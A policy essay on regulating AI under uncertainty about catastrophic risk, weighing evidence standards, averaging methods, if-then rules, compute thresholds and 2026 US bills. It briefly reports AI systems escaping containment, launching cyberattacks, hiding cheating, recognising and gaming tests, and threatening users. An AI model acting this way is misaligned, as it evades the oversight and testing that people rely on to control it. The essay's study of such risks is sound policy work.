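This reply works well against the principle as worded, but less well against the milder demand that officials explain themselves. On climate change, officials can point to measured temperatures and a physical theory, and Tokson concedes that AI is more uncertain. He also relies on a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. The median estimate from the XPT's AI experts was lower, at 3%, but it covered only the years to 2100.

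Officials can sometimes justify rules without relying on a forecast. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* describes AI agents that had recently escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. Anyone can check whether these things happened. They are a good reason for rules about containing and monitoring AI agents, but they don't show how likely such agents are to kill everyone.

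Existing law doesn't always put the burden of proof on the regulator. In the United States, a drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, while a company can usually sell a new toaster without prior approval. Lawmakers treat medicines differently partly because untested ones have hurt many people. So they judge how dangerous a product is before deciding who must prove what, and a burden of proof can't replace that judgment.

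Governments need some justification for inaction too. A state that lets a company build a system that might kill bystanders puts the company's freedom ahead of the safety of people who never agreed to the risk. A ban is certain to burden its targets, though, while the harm to bystanders may never happen. That is a reason to demand good evidence for a ban, but it doesn't make the absence of rules a neutral choice.

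Failure to meet a burden of proof also doesn't show that AI is safe. A legislature may decline to regulate because it lacks evidence of danger, just as a jury may acquit without finding that the defendant is probably innocent.

### Uncertainty is not safety

The blogger Scott Alexander calls confusing these two things the "safe uncertainty fallacy". In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of it. Cowen had written that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology, just as nobody foresaw those of fire or the printing press. He called extinction by AI one distant possibility among many and concluded that society should go ahead with the technology.

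Alexander asks us to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. It would be little reassurance that no starship has ever killed anyone. Listing 100 things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill us, wouldn't make the risk 1%, because someone could halve that figure by listing 100 more. We also can't call the risk zero just because nobody has proved otherwise. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had studied the question.

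Alexander is right that we can't conclude from ignorance that AI is safe, but we can't conclude that it is dangerous either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked whether the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. He thinks being 99% sure it won't would be overconfident, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his answer 700 times too high. Cowen also has a better argument than the one Alexander attacks. He says stories of destruction are easier to tell than stories of how a complicated world adapts. If so, people who think about AI risk for a long time may end up too pessimistic.

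Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, though they don't say that AI is safe or that governments should do nothing. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. They promised to argue for the claim later, but it is a forecast about extinction and needs the same kind of support as the forecasts they reject.

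### Why keep the numbers at all?

People mean very different things by "serious" or "negligible" risk, so these words are a poor substitute for probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was *only* 15%. They would reserve "techno-optimist" for people whose figure is about a thousand times lower. They tell the story to show that numbers confuse policymakers, but it also shows that numbers are useful, because without the 15% nobody would have known how worried Khan was.

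Numbers also make it easier to follow a changing situation. In the winter before Russia invaded Ukraine, some newspapers explained why it wouldn't and others warned that it might. On Metaculus, the forecast of an invasion before 2023 rose from 34% on 15 December 2021 to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. This is a single success, on the kind of political question where forecasters have a record, so it doesn't make anyone's q more believable. But a government could use the same method for AI by asking forecasters now how much a particular event, such as an AI-run attack on a power grid, would change their estimates. If the event then happens, the government can check whether they changed their estimates as they said they would.

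### Shrinking a noisy estimate

A sensible person who gets a surprising reading from an unreliable thermometer combines it with what she already thought, which statisticians call her prior. The less reliable the reading, the closer she stays to her prior. This adjustment is called shrinkage, and critics sometimes assume that it must lower AI forecasts.

It lowers them only if the prior is low. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10%, and a government thinks that the forecast and its own prior are equally likely to be wrong by any given factor. The best central estimate is then the square root of the two numbers multiplied together:

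| Government's prior | Forecast | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 10% | 20% |

People disagree about the prior probability that AI will kill humanity. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander notes that none of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests a prior near zero. But he also counts about a dozen times in human evolution when a more intelligent species arose, and says it wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a prior near 100%. His own estimate is 33%. People will prefer whichever count fits their existing view of the risk.

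The case for shrinkage is stronger when officials choose among many proposals. Suppose 100 safety measures are each worth exactly $1 billion, and estimates of their value typically miss by half a billion in either direction. Officials will pick the measure with the highest estimate, which will be about $2.25 billion. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It probably inflates some claims about AI, since people look for the most alarming risk and the most promising remedy. But a critic who searches the literature for the highest estimate of regulation's costs will be misled in the same way.

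### Which average?

Suppose a government thinks the risk that AI kills everyone is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%. The arithmetic mean, which adds the two and divides by two, is about 5%. The geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the square root, is about 0.3%. A government that needs a single figure needs to know which mean to use.

A rule might remove a tenth of the risk but slow medical progress enough to cause 10 million deaths. If the risk is 10%, the rule saves 80 million lives in expectation. If the risk is 0.01%, it saves 80,000. The average is about 40 million, which is what the rule would save if the risk were known to be 5%. Officials who instead used the geometric mean, about 0.3%, would estimate that the rule saves 2.5 million lives, and they would reject it. Cost-benefit decisions call for the arithmetic mean because lives saved are proportional to the risk.

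The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* shows how much the choice can matter. Its author asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, about six steps that would lead from the invention of AGI to a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control system. The steps include safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones and the system becoming powerful enough to disempower humanity. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%.

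The author then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiply the answers together, 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of the runs and 50% or more in about 5% of them. One low answer is enough to bring the risk below 3%, because later answers can't raise it. With four answers of 60% and one of 10%, the risk is only 1.3% even if the last answer is 100%.

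The essay's headline estimate is the geometric mean of the runs, 1.6%. But the author reports that the simple mean was still close to 15%, the central estimate of the Future Fund, the charitable fund that ran the essay contest. Both numbers summarize the same 5,000 results, so the simulation didn't show that the expected harm was lower than people had thought.

To explain why averages mislead, the author imagines a clothes shop that orders lopsided trousers after learning that the average person has 1.97 legs. The shop should indeed ignore the average. But a health service needs that figure to work out how many artificial legs to order, and a government deciding whether to pay for protection is more like the health service.

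The simulation also treats the six answers as unrelated, but someone who is pessimistic about one step is probably pessimistic about the others. titotal illustrates the problem with the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, assuming he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. A candidate who survives the early stages is more likely to survive the later ones, so the true chance was higher. If answers about AI are linked in the same way, the simulation had too few runs with very high risks, and its simple mean was too low.

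The arithmetic mean also has a serious weakness, because extreme opinions can dominate it. If 99 forecasters say 0.01% and one says 100%, the mean is just over 1%, and nearly all of that comes from one person. A geometric mean is less sensitive to a single high guess, which can make it useful for combining many people's opinions (although a single answer of zero would make the whole mean zero). But a government should weight each estimate by how likely it thinks that estimate is to be right, and then take the arithmetic mean, rather than count every forecaster equally. If it thought the 10% estimate had one chance in ten of being right, the mean would be about 1%. The rule would then save 8 million lives and lose 10 million, and the government should reject it.

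### Planning for the worst case

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. The best known is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson reports that many scholars of regulation think precaution can be right when a new technology poses a real but unmeasurable risk of catastrophe. Tokson also argues that maximin favours meaningful AI regulation over waiting, because the worst outcome without rules is extinction, while the worst outcome with them is that society loses some useful technology.

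The maximin argument for regulation would work if regulation made extinction impossible, but no realistic law does. Developers might break the law, another country might ignore it, or the tests it requires might miss the danger, so extinction is possible whether or not the law passes. Regulation could also cause a catastrophe. Maximin can't rank the options when every one of them has a worst case that bad.

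A good law makes the worst case less likely, but maximin doesn't count that as a benefit. Tokson in effect relies on probabilities anyway, by applying the rule only to "nontrivial" risks and by praising regulation that reduces them. Without those qualifications, maximin would be even more vulnerable to Pascal's mugging than expected value is.

### Policies for more than one estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments take a less drastic approach and adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The reader who had complained about their confidence agreed, but asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is *high*.

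The table shows why that matters. Its figures are benefits minus costs per American. The costs ($6 for disclosure, $300 for licensing and $12,750 for a five-year pause) and the two values of p × q (1% and 0.01%) come from the earlier cost-benefit example. The assumption that disclosure removes 1% of the risk, licensing 10% and a pause 30% is purely illustrative.

| Policy | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 0.01% | Average, if both are equally likely |
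|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Disclosure | +$994 | +$4 | +$499 |
| Licensing | +$9,700 | −$200 | +$4,750 |
| Five-year pause | +$17,250 | −$12,450 | +$2,400 |

Disclosure is the only rule that has a net benefit in both cases, so it suits anyone who wants to avoid a loss in either. But if the risk is 1%, choosing disclosure over licensing forgoes more than $8,700 a person. A government that accepts only policies that work at negligible risk is therefore betting heavily that the risk isn't high. At zero risk, disclosure fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test too, unless the reports also help with everyday problems such as fraud.

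Officials who don't trust any single forecast can ask how likely the higher estimate would have to be to change their decision. In this example, licensing does better on average than disclosure if the 1% figure has more than about a 2.3% chance of being right, and better than a pause if that chance is below about 62%. Two officials who put the chance at 10% and 50% can therefore disagree about AI and still both vote for licensing. This result depends on the assumed effects of each rule, though, and the example leaves out damage to competition and any catastrophe that a rule might cause.

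### How much evidence is enough?

Some critics of early rules would rather wait for better evidence than work with such ranges. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted AI rules to rest on "empirical evidence and science". In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, later a leader of California's policy report, and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that evidence of risks should meet a high standard before governments commit to far-reaching policies. Supporters of this approach want to know AI's *marginal* risk, which is the danger it adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as a search engine.

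They want governments to act in the meantime. By 2025 they were calling for legal protection for outside researchers who probe a model for flaws, as well as the disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting in California's report. They also favoured defences that help whether or not AI causes the harm, such as better computer security and checks by companies that sell biological materials.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that setting a high standard of evidence for regulation can keep that evidence from appearing. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents could be used against them in court. Some harms are hard to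 measure, and others come without warning, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth mission after nine successful ones.

Casper and colleagues also point to industries that demanded more evidence in order to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and compare this with similar statements about climate change and AI. The resemblance is weak evidence about AI, because people remember warnings that turned out to be right better than they remember the doctors and engineers who correctly said that a danger was unproven. Fears that particle accelerators would destroy the Earth, for instance, haven't come true. Casper and colleagues also complain that *A Path* didn't disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. It should have disclosed them, but the omission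 doesn't make the article's argument wrong.

The most useful idea from Casper and colleagues is the distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how they do it and often requires them to produce information, as food companies must for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since those rules would supply the missing knowledge. They list 15 process measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

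The two camps agree on most of what governments should do first. They differ over how much proof a costly rule needs, and perhaps over how much process rules cost. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models practically negligible, which is plausible for a handful of large developers. The burden wasn't negligible under GDPR, where the app developers complained mainly about paperwork. But demanding proof carries its own risk of capture. Tran and colleagues describe "information capture", in which companies gain control of a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. A higher standard of evidence gives companies more opportunities to do this.

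The latest official statement of the problem, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), restates the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early, which can entrench ineffective measures, and waiting too long. The report recommends no policy, and its writing group included members of both camps, among them Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor. A UN scientific panel was less balanced in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, but the account mentions no matching danger in acting too soon.

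The earlier example can show when waiting makes sense. The rule caused 10 million deaths and prevented 80 million if the risk was 10%, but almost none if it was 0.01%. Passing it now saves a net 30 million lives on average. If research will eventually reveal which risk is correct, a government that waits can pass the rule only if it is needed, which saves a net 35 million on average, provided the answer comes in time. Waiting is worse if the chance that dangerous AI arrives first is more than about one in seven. For a rule that causes only 1 million deaths, waiting is worse if that chance is above about 1%.

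The calculation assumes that lawmakers would never repeal a rule that research had shown to be useless. If they would, acting early would do less harm, so the result depends heavily on whether early measures become entrenched, as Bengio and colleagues fear. The calculation also assumes that research will settle the question, but their report gives reasons for doubt. AI models now more often recognise when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Clear evidence may therefore become harder to get while a government waits for it.

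## Which rules hold up against all three objections?

Better evidence about AI may come slowly or not at all, so governments need to know which measures are worth adopting without it. Hiring experts costs little and is easy to undo, while a ban on training large models costs a great deal and could last for decades.

### How likely must early arrival be?

Rearranging the inequality p × q × r × L > C gives the lowest p that justifies a measure:

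**p > C ÷ (q × r × L)**

The table applies this to six measures, with L at $10 million per American. The costs of disclosure, approval and a pause come from the earlier cost-benefit example. The other costs and all the values of r are illustrative. The if-then rule imposes most of its cost only if AI reaches a stated capability, and the calculation assumes AI reaches it whenever transformative AI arrives early.

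| Measure | Cost per American over ten years | Assumed r | Lowest p if q = 5% | Lowest p if q = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government expertise and monitoring | $3 | 1% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Disclosure and incident reports | $6 | 1% | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| Outside audits | $30 | 3% | 0.2% | 2% |
| If-then rule | $60, plus $300 if triggered | 5% | 0.24% | 2.7% |
| Approval before release | $300 | 10% | 0.6% | 6% |
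| Five-year pause | $12,750 | 30% | 8.5% | 85% |

The LEAP experts gave AGI a roughly 20% chance of arriving by 2039. At that p, every measure passes if q is 5%, and all but the pause pass if q is 0.5%. So people who disagree a good deal about timelines can still agree on measures other than a pause.

The result for approval is fragile, though, because the table leaves out harm to competition. If approval did as much damage as the app study attributed to GDPR, about $1,940 per person when applied to AI, the lowest p would rise to 4.5% with the higher q and to 45% with the lower one. For approval, the size of the harm to competition matters more than exactly when transformative AI arrives.

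| Measure | Easy to reverse? | Effect on competition | Hardest objection | Does it help if arrival is late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Yes, by cutting a budget | Almost none | Capture, if companies hire the staff away | Yes, staff keep learning |
| Disclosure | Yes, though published facts stay public | Small, with exemptions | Mugging, if nobody reads the reports and r is near zero | Yes, it builds a record |
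| Audits | Fairly | Harder on small companies | Capture, if auditors depend on the companies they check | Yes, auditors gain practice |
| If-then rule | Yes, until it triggers | Small until it triggers | Calibration, because somebody has to choose the right trigger | Yes, if lawmakers update it |
| Approval | Hard, once an agency and approved companies depend on it | Large | Entrenchment | Somewhat, after years of cost |
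| Pause | The ban is, but a lost lead may not be | Freezes the domestic market and helps foreign rivals | Calibration, because it needs a high p and q | Little, if it ends before the danger comes |

Expertise, disclosure and audits hold up against all three objections on almost any plausible numbers. An if-then rule holds up if its trigger works. An approval requirement holds up only if there is good evidence that it won't shut out challengers, and a pause holds up only if q has a value that nobody can currently verify.

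### Who checks the companies?

Government expertise is cheap, and the more expensive measures depend on it to work well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, must evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. With too few staff, CAISI would miss many deadlines, and developers could release those models before the evaluations were finished.

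Private auditors could do some of this work, but hardly any exist. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* concludes that government must do the checking first and hand it over gradually if a healthy audit industry develops. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article, argues instead that because adequate safety tests don't exist yet, the government should license private verifiers now to attract money and talent to the science of testing.

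The case for starting with government seems stronger while there are only about five frontier developers, because an auditor with so few possible clients would find it risky to offend one. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in the House in July 2026 would at least require a yearly report on whether the audit industry remains independent of the companies. It would also create a public register of frontier developers and give them 72 hours to report serious incidents.

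Auditors can also learn more than they are free to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on missing evidence. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, but that is better than having only the company's.

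The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also relies on audits. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before they know the standards. The accord costs little and is easy to reverse, but that also makes it easy for a company to withdraw if its auditor causes it trouble.

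### An if-then rule from trigger to response

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons, and works like this:

1. A regulator or company names a dangerous capability. Here it is the ability to coach someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The trigger is a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, that this person could make and release a catastrophic weapon.
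2. Developers test for the capability. The ideal experiment would compare novices who have the model with novices who don't, but nobody can let them make real weapons. Testers can use a harmless pathogen instead, or start with simple biology questions. A model that does badly on easy questions is probably far from the trigger.
3. The response begins when tests suggest that the capability is near, which leaves a buffer for mistakes.
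4. The developer may then release the model only if determined attackers can't get the dangerous advice out of it. It must also protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them.
5. A developer that can't do both must not release the model or even keep it. In practice, it has to stop development before it gets that far.

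People can accept such a rule even if they disagree about timelines. Those who think dangerous AI will arrive soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive can expect to pay for little more than the tests. The idea also appeals to people who want strong evidence before regulating. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, pointed out that these people had proposed a similar "blueprint" that matches possible capabilities and harms to policy responses.

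An if-then rule can fail if the tests miss the capability that should trigger it. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability* that most tests limit how much computing an AI agent may use, and that raising the limit lets the agent solve harder tasks. A model could therefore stay below a trigger in a test with a low limit, then cross it when a customer pays to run it for longer. Testers can raise their limits too, but they can't try every prompt and tool that users will think of later.

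People can also disagree about whether a trigger has been reached. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets when AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In a November 2026 filing for investors, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's estimate was too uncertain to settle the question, so the outcome depends on who decides, which under a voluntary policy is the company.

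Some proposals don't specify a trigger. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024) suggests a treaty to halt AI development when it gets too close to loss of control, and lets national safety institutes decide when that is. A reader complained that this postpones the crucial part of the solution. Experts may well choose a better trigger than diplomats would, but countries would be agreeing to a pause without knowing what could start it.

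Even a clear trigger may come too late. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, and the necessary safeguards take a year to build. Task length then grows eightfold during that year. A rule meant to restrict AI that can do 80-hour tasks would have to trigger at 10 hours, when the danger still looks remote and companies have a good case for waiting.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that companies should pause because AI has already passed triggers we would have chosen in 2020, such as appearing to deceive people. It fairly warns that people easily get used to things they once found alarming. But triggers chosen in 2020 might have been bad ones, since a model can deceive a tester without being able to do much harm. Karnofsky himself expected many tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived after a year or two.

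He also accepted that voluntary commitments won't hold if careless competitors race ahead, and suggested that early ones include an escape clause for that case. He hoped the methods would be mature enough within about two years for lawmakers to use. That time has passed, and METR now finds that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six candidate triggers, which lawmakers could use as a starting point.

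### Rules that expire

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, and they can schedule a review before then to learn how the rule has worked. Suppose Congress passes a law in 2027 that requires agency approval for AI releases and expires after three years. Six months before it expires, the agency reports how many releases it delayed, how many dangerous flaws it found and how many startups gave up. Congress then renews the law, changes it or lets it lapse.

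The gain from letting a rule expire comes from what lawmakers learn before they vote on renewing it. The shorter term doesn't by itself make the rule better value, because three years of approval would cost $90 per person instead of $300 but would cover only three of the years in which AI might arrive.

Legislators may not learn much from a review held before the law expires. If there has been no catastrophe, supporters will credit the law and critics will say there was never any danger. Busy legislators may renew the law without reading the review. And because the expiry date isn't tied to AI's progress, the law could lapse just before the systems it was written for arrive.

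A temporary safety rule also expires if Congress is deadlocked, so companies that dislike it only have to block its renewal, which is easier than repealing a permanent rule. By contrast, a June 2026 draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed to override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), so a deadlock afterwards would have returned power to the states.

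Sunset clauses make the most sense for approval rules and pauses, which do the most damage if they turn out to be mistakes. Incident reporting is a small enough burden to keep, and a gap in the records would make later rules worse.

### The 10^26 threshold

Lawmakers usually decide which models a rule covers by the number of operations used in training. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26, as did a 2025 bill in Congress that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the threshold was deliberately high, to cover only the most advanced models.

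A threshold of 10^26 operations may already be too high. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X in early December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations than that.

Whether the law covers those models depends on which computing it counts. California's SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure also includes these later stages, so a model below 10^26 on Anthropic's count should be below California's threshold. The EU also counts computing used to generate synthetic training data, and its threshold for the heavier duties is ten times lower, so its rules probably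 still cover many of these models.

Outsiders can only guess which models fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models had probably taken more than that to train and that several of its Opus models had taken less. SB 53 still applies to Anthropic if even one of its models is above the threshold. But the law's safety frameworks and incident reports cover only models above the threshold, so the state might never hear of a serious incident involving a model below it. A new company that trained only efficient models could avoid the law altogether.

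Better training methods will make the problem worse. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods discovered since are about three times as efficient. If so, a developer could now build an equally capable model with about 10^26. If efficiency then tripled every year, such a model would need only about 10^25 two years later. International agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres would have the same problem.

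A threshold can also become too low, which was Sacks's complaint about the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's draft bill. Both complaints can be right, because cheaper computing lets harmless startups exceed a threshold while better methods let dangerous models stay below it. California can consider Anthropic's figures in its first yearly review, in 2027.

One possible replacement is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measures. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, which makes this another if-then commitment. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, when models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's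 chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praises loss as a research tool but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures reflect the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but outsiders can't check them without access to the company. For now, the most practical rule may be to cover any developer that passes a compute threshold or has a model that performs as well as the leading ones. Companies with low revenue could remain exempt from the heavier duties.

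### The federal proposals of 2026

Members of Congress proposed several bills in late 2026, none of which had become law by early December. The table shows where these bills and the accord fall in the ranking.

| Proposal | Place on the ranking | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Outside audits, voluntary | Safety teams and outside auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside audits, with emergency powers | Licensed private verifiers, but no binding federal safety standards |
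| SAFE AI Act draft | Close to approval, with power to order a slowdown | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards, liability |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | A licence for each advanced model |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Pause and ban | No superintelligence, and a halt to advanced development |

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act like its flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the July version for licensing independent organisations to judge each developer's safety framework, rather than writing technical standards into law. That approach should stay useful for longer than a compute threshold. But without binding standards, these organisations may approve whatever companies already do.

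The July version would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Each violation could cost up to $10 million per day. Such a power has almost no drawbacks until somebody uses it. The hearing also puts the burden of proof on the government, as Narayanan and Kapoor would want. A Secretary could still misuse the power against a company the president disliked, so the courts would have to act quickly.

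The July bill would have barred states from adding new duties on catastrophic AI risk. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that neither Trahan's revised version nor the other two regulatory bills would override stronger state laws. Leaving those laws in place protects the public if Congress has done too little, but companies may have to follow several sets of rules. Illinois has now joined California and New York in passing a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

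Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the most open to the charge of entrenchment, because developers would need approval for each advanced model. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that Congress already failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves. He is glad that the biggest AI companies are asking for regulation, but their requests are what make critics suspicious. The bill may add less of a burden than it seems to, since Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach.

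The SAFE AI Act draft has sponsors from both parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs points out that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. These incidents, like those Bengio described to the UN, support containment rules better than they support the draft's strongest power, which would let CAISI limit how fast companies' capabilities grow.

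Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three regulatory bills but worry that most of it would take effect only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, those parts would start around the end of 2028. But the power to halt a dangerous model would start almost immediately. This combination fits Ord's advice to add fast measures in case transformative AI arrives early, without giving up slower ones.

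A weak law could also make it harder to pass a stronger one. Hashim (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's leaked draft in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. He says the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Congress sometimes loses interest in a problem after passing a law about it. But New York amended its AI law within months, so an early law needn't be the last. The danger is greatest when a weak federal law also stops the states from doing more.

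Anthropic's chief executive has since called for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The risk assessments are easy to justify on the ranking. The speed limit needs a reliable measure of how fast AI is improving, and the dispute over Anthropic's own threshold suggests nobody has one yet.

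Senator Bernie Sanders, who calls AI a national emergency, and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. Their bill would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. The magazine *Reason* objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. If so, it would do harm immediately, whether or not superintelligence was near. Casar later called banning AI that builds better AI a priority. A ban limited to that would leave most current products alone and would be easier to defend.

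### What if cheap measures are too weak?

In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his doubts about policies that help only if powerful AI arrives soon. Until then he had advocated measures such as outside testing, better government monitoring of the economy and stronger security at AI companies, which would be useful whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040. But he increasingly worried that it might come by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and thought these measures would then almost certainly not be enough. He also hesitated to campaign on alarming predictions, because people might ignore later warnings if the predictions proved wrong.

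The ranking has the same problem. Expertise, disclosure and audits together cost less than $40 per American, but on the table's assumptions they remove at most about 5% of the risk. If the chance of an early catastrophe is 1%, they reduce it to 0.95% at best. They are excellent value, but a government that adopts only measures nobody could regret may be badly unprepared if transformative AI arrives early.

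The cost of a pause depends heavily on when transformative AI would arrive, although some campaigners think a pause is right whatever the date and so deny that there is a dilemma. If AI would have added one percentage point a year to growth, Americans would be about 10% poorer in the tenth year of a pause, a loss of roughly $8,500 each in that year alone. A five-year pause would cost less but do little about a danger that arrived in 2050.

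A better response to Clark's worry is to create strong powers now and use them only if needed. Emergency orders and if-then rules both do this, but they work only if somebody notices the danger in time, so even the strongest of them depends on the few dollars per person spent on expertise. If the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, Congress has time to create an emergency power and hire people who know when to use it, but probably not to build a licensing agency.
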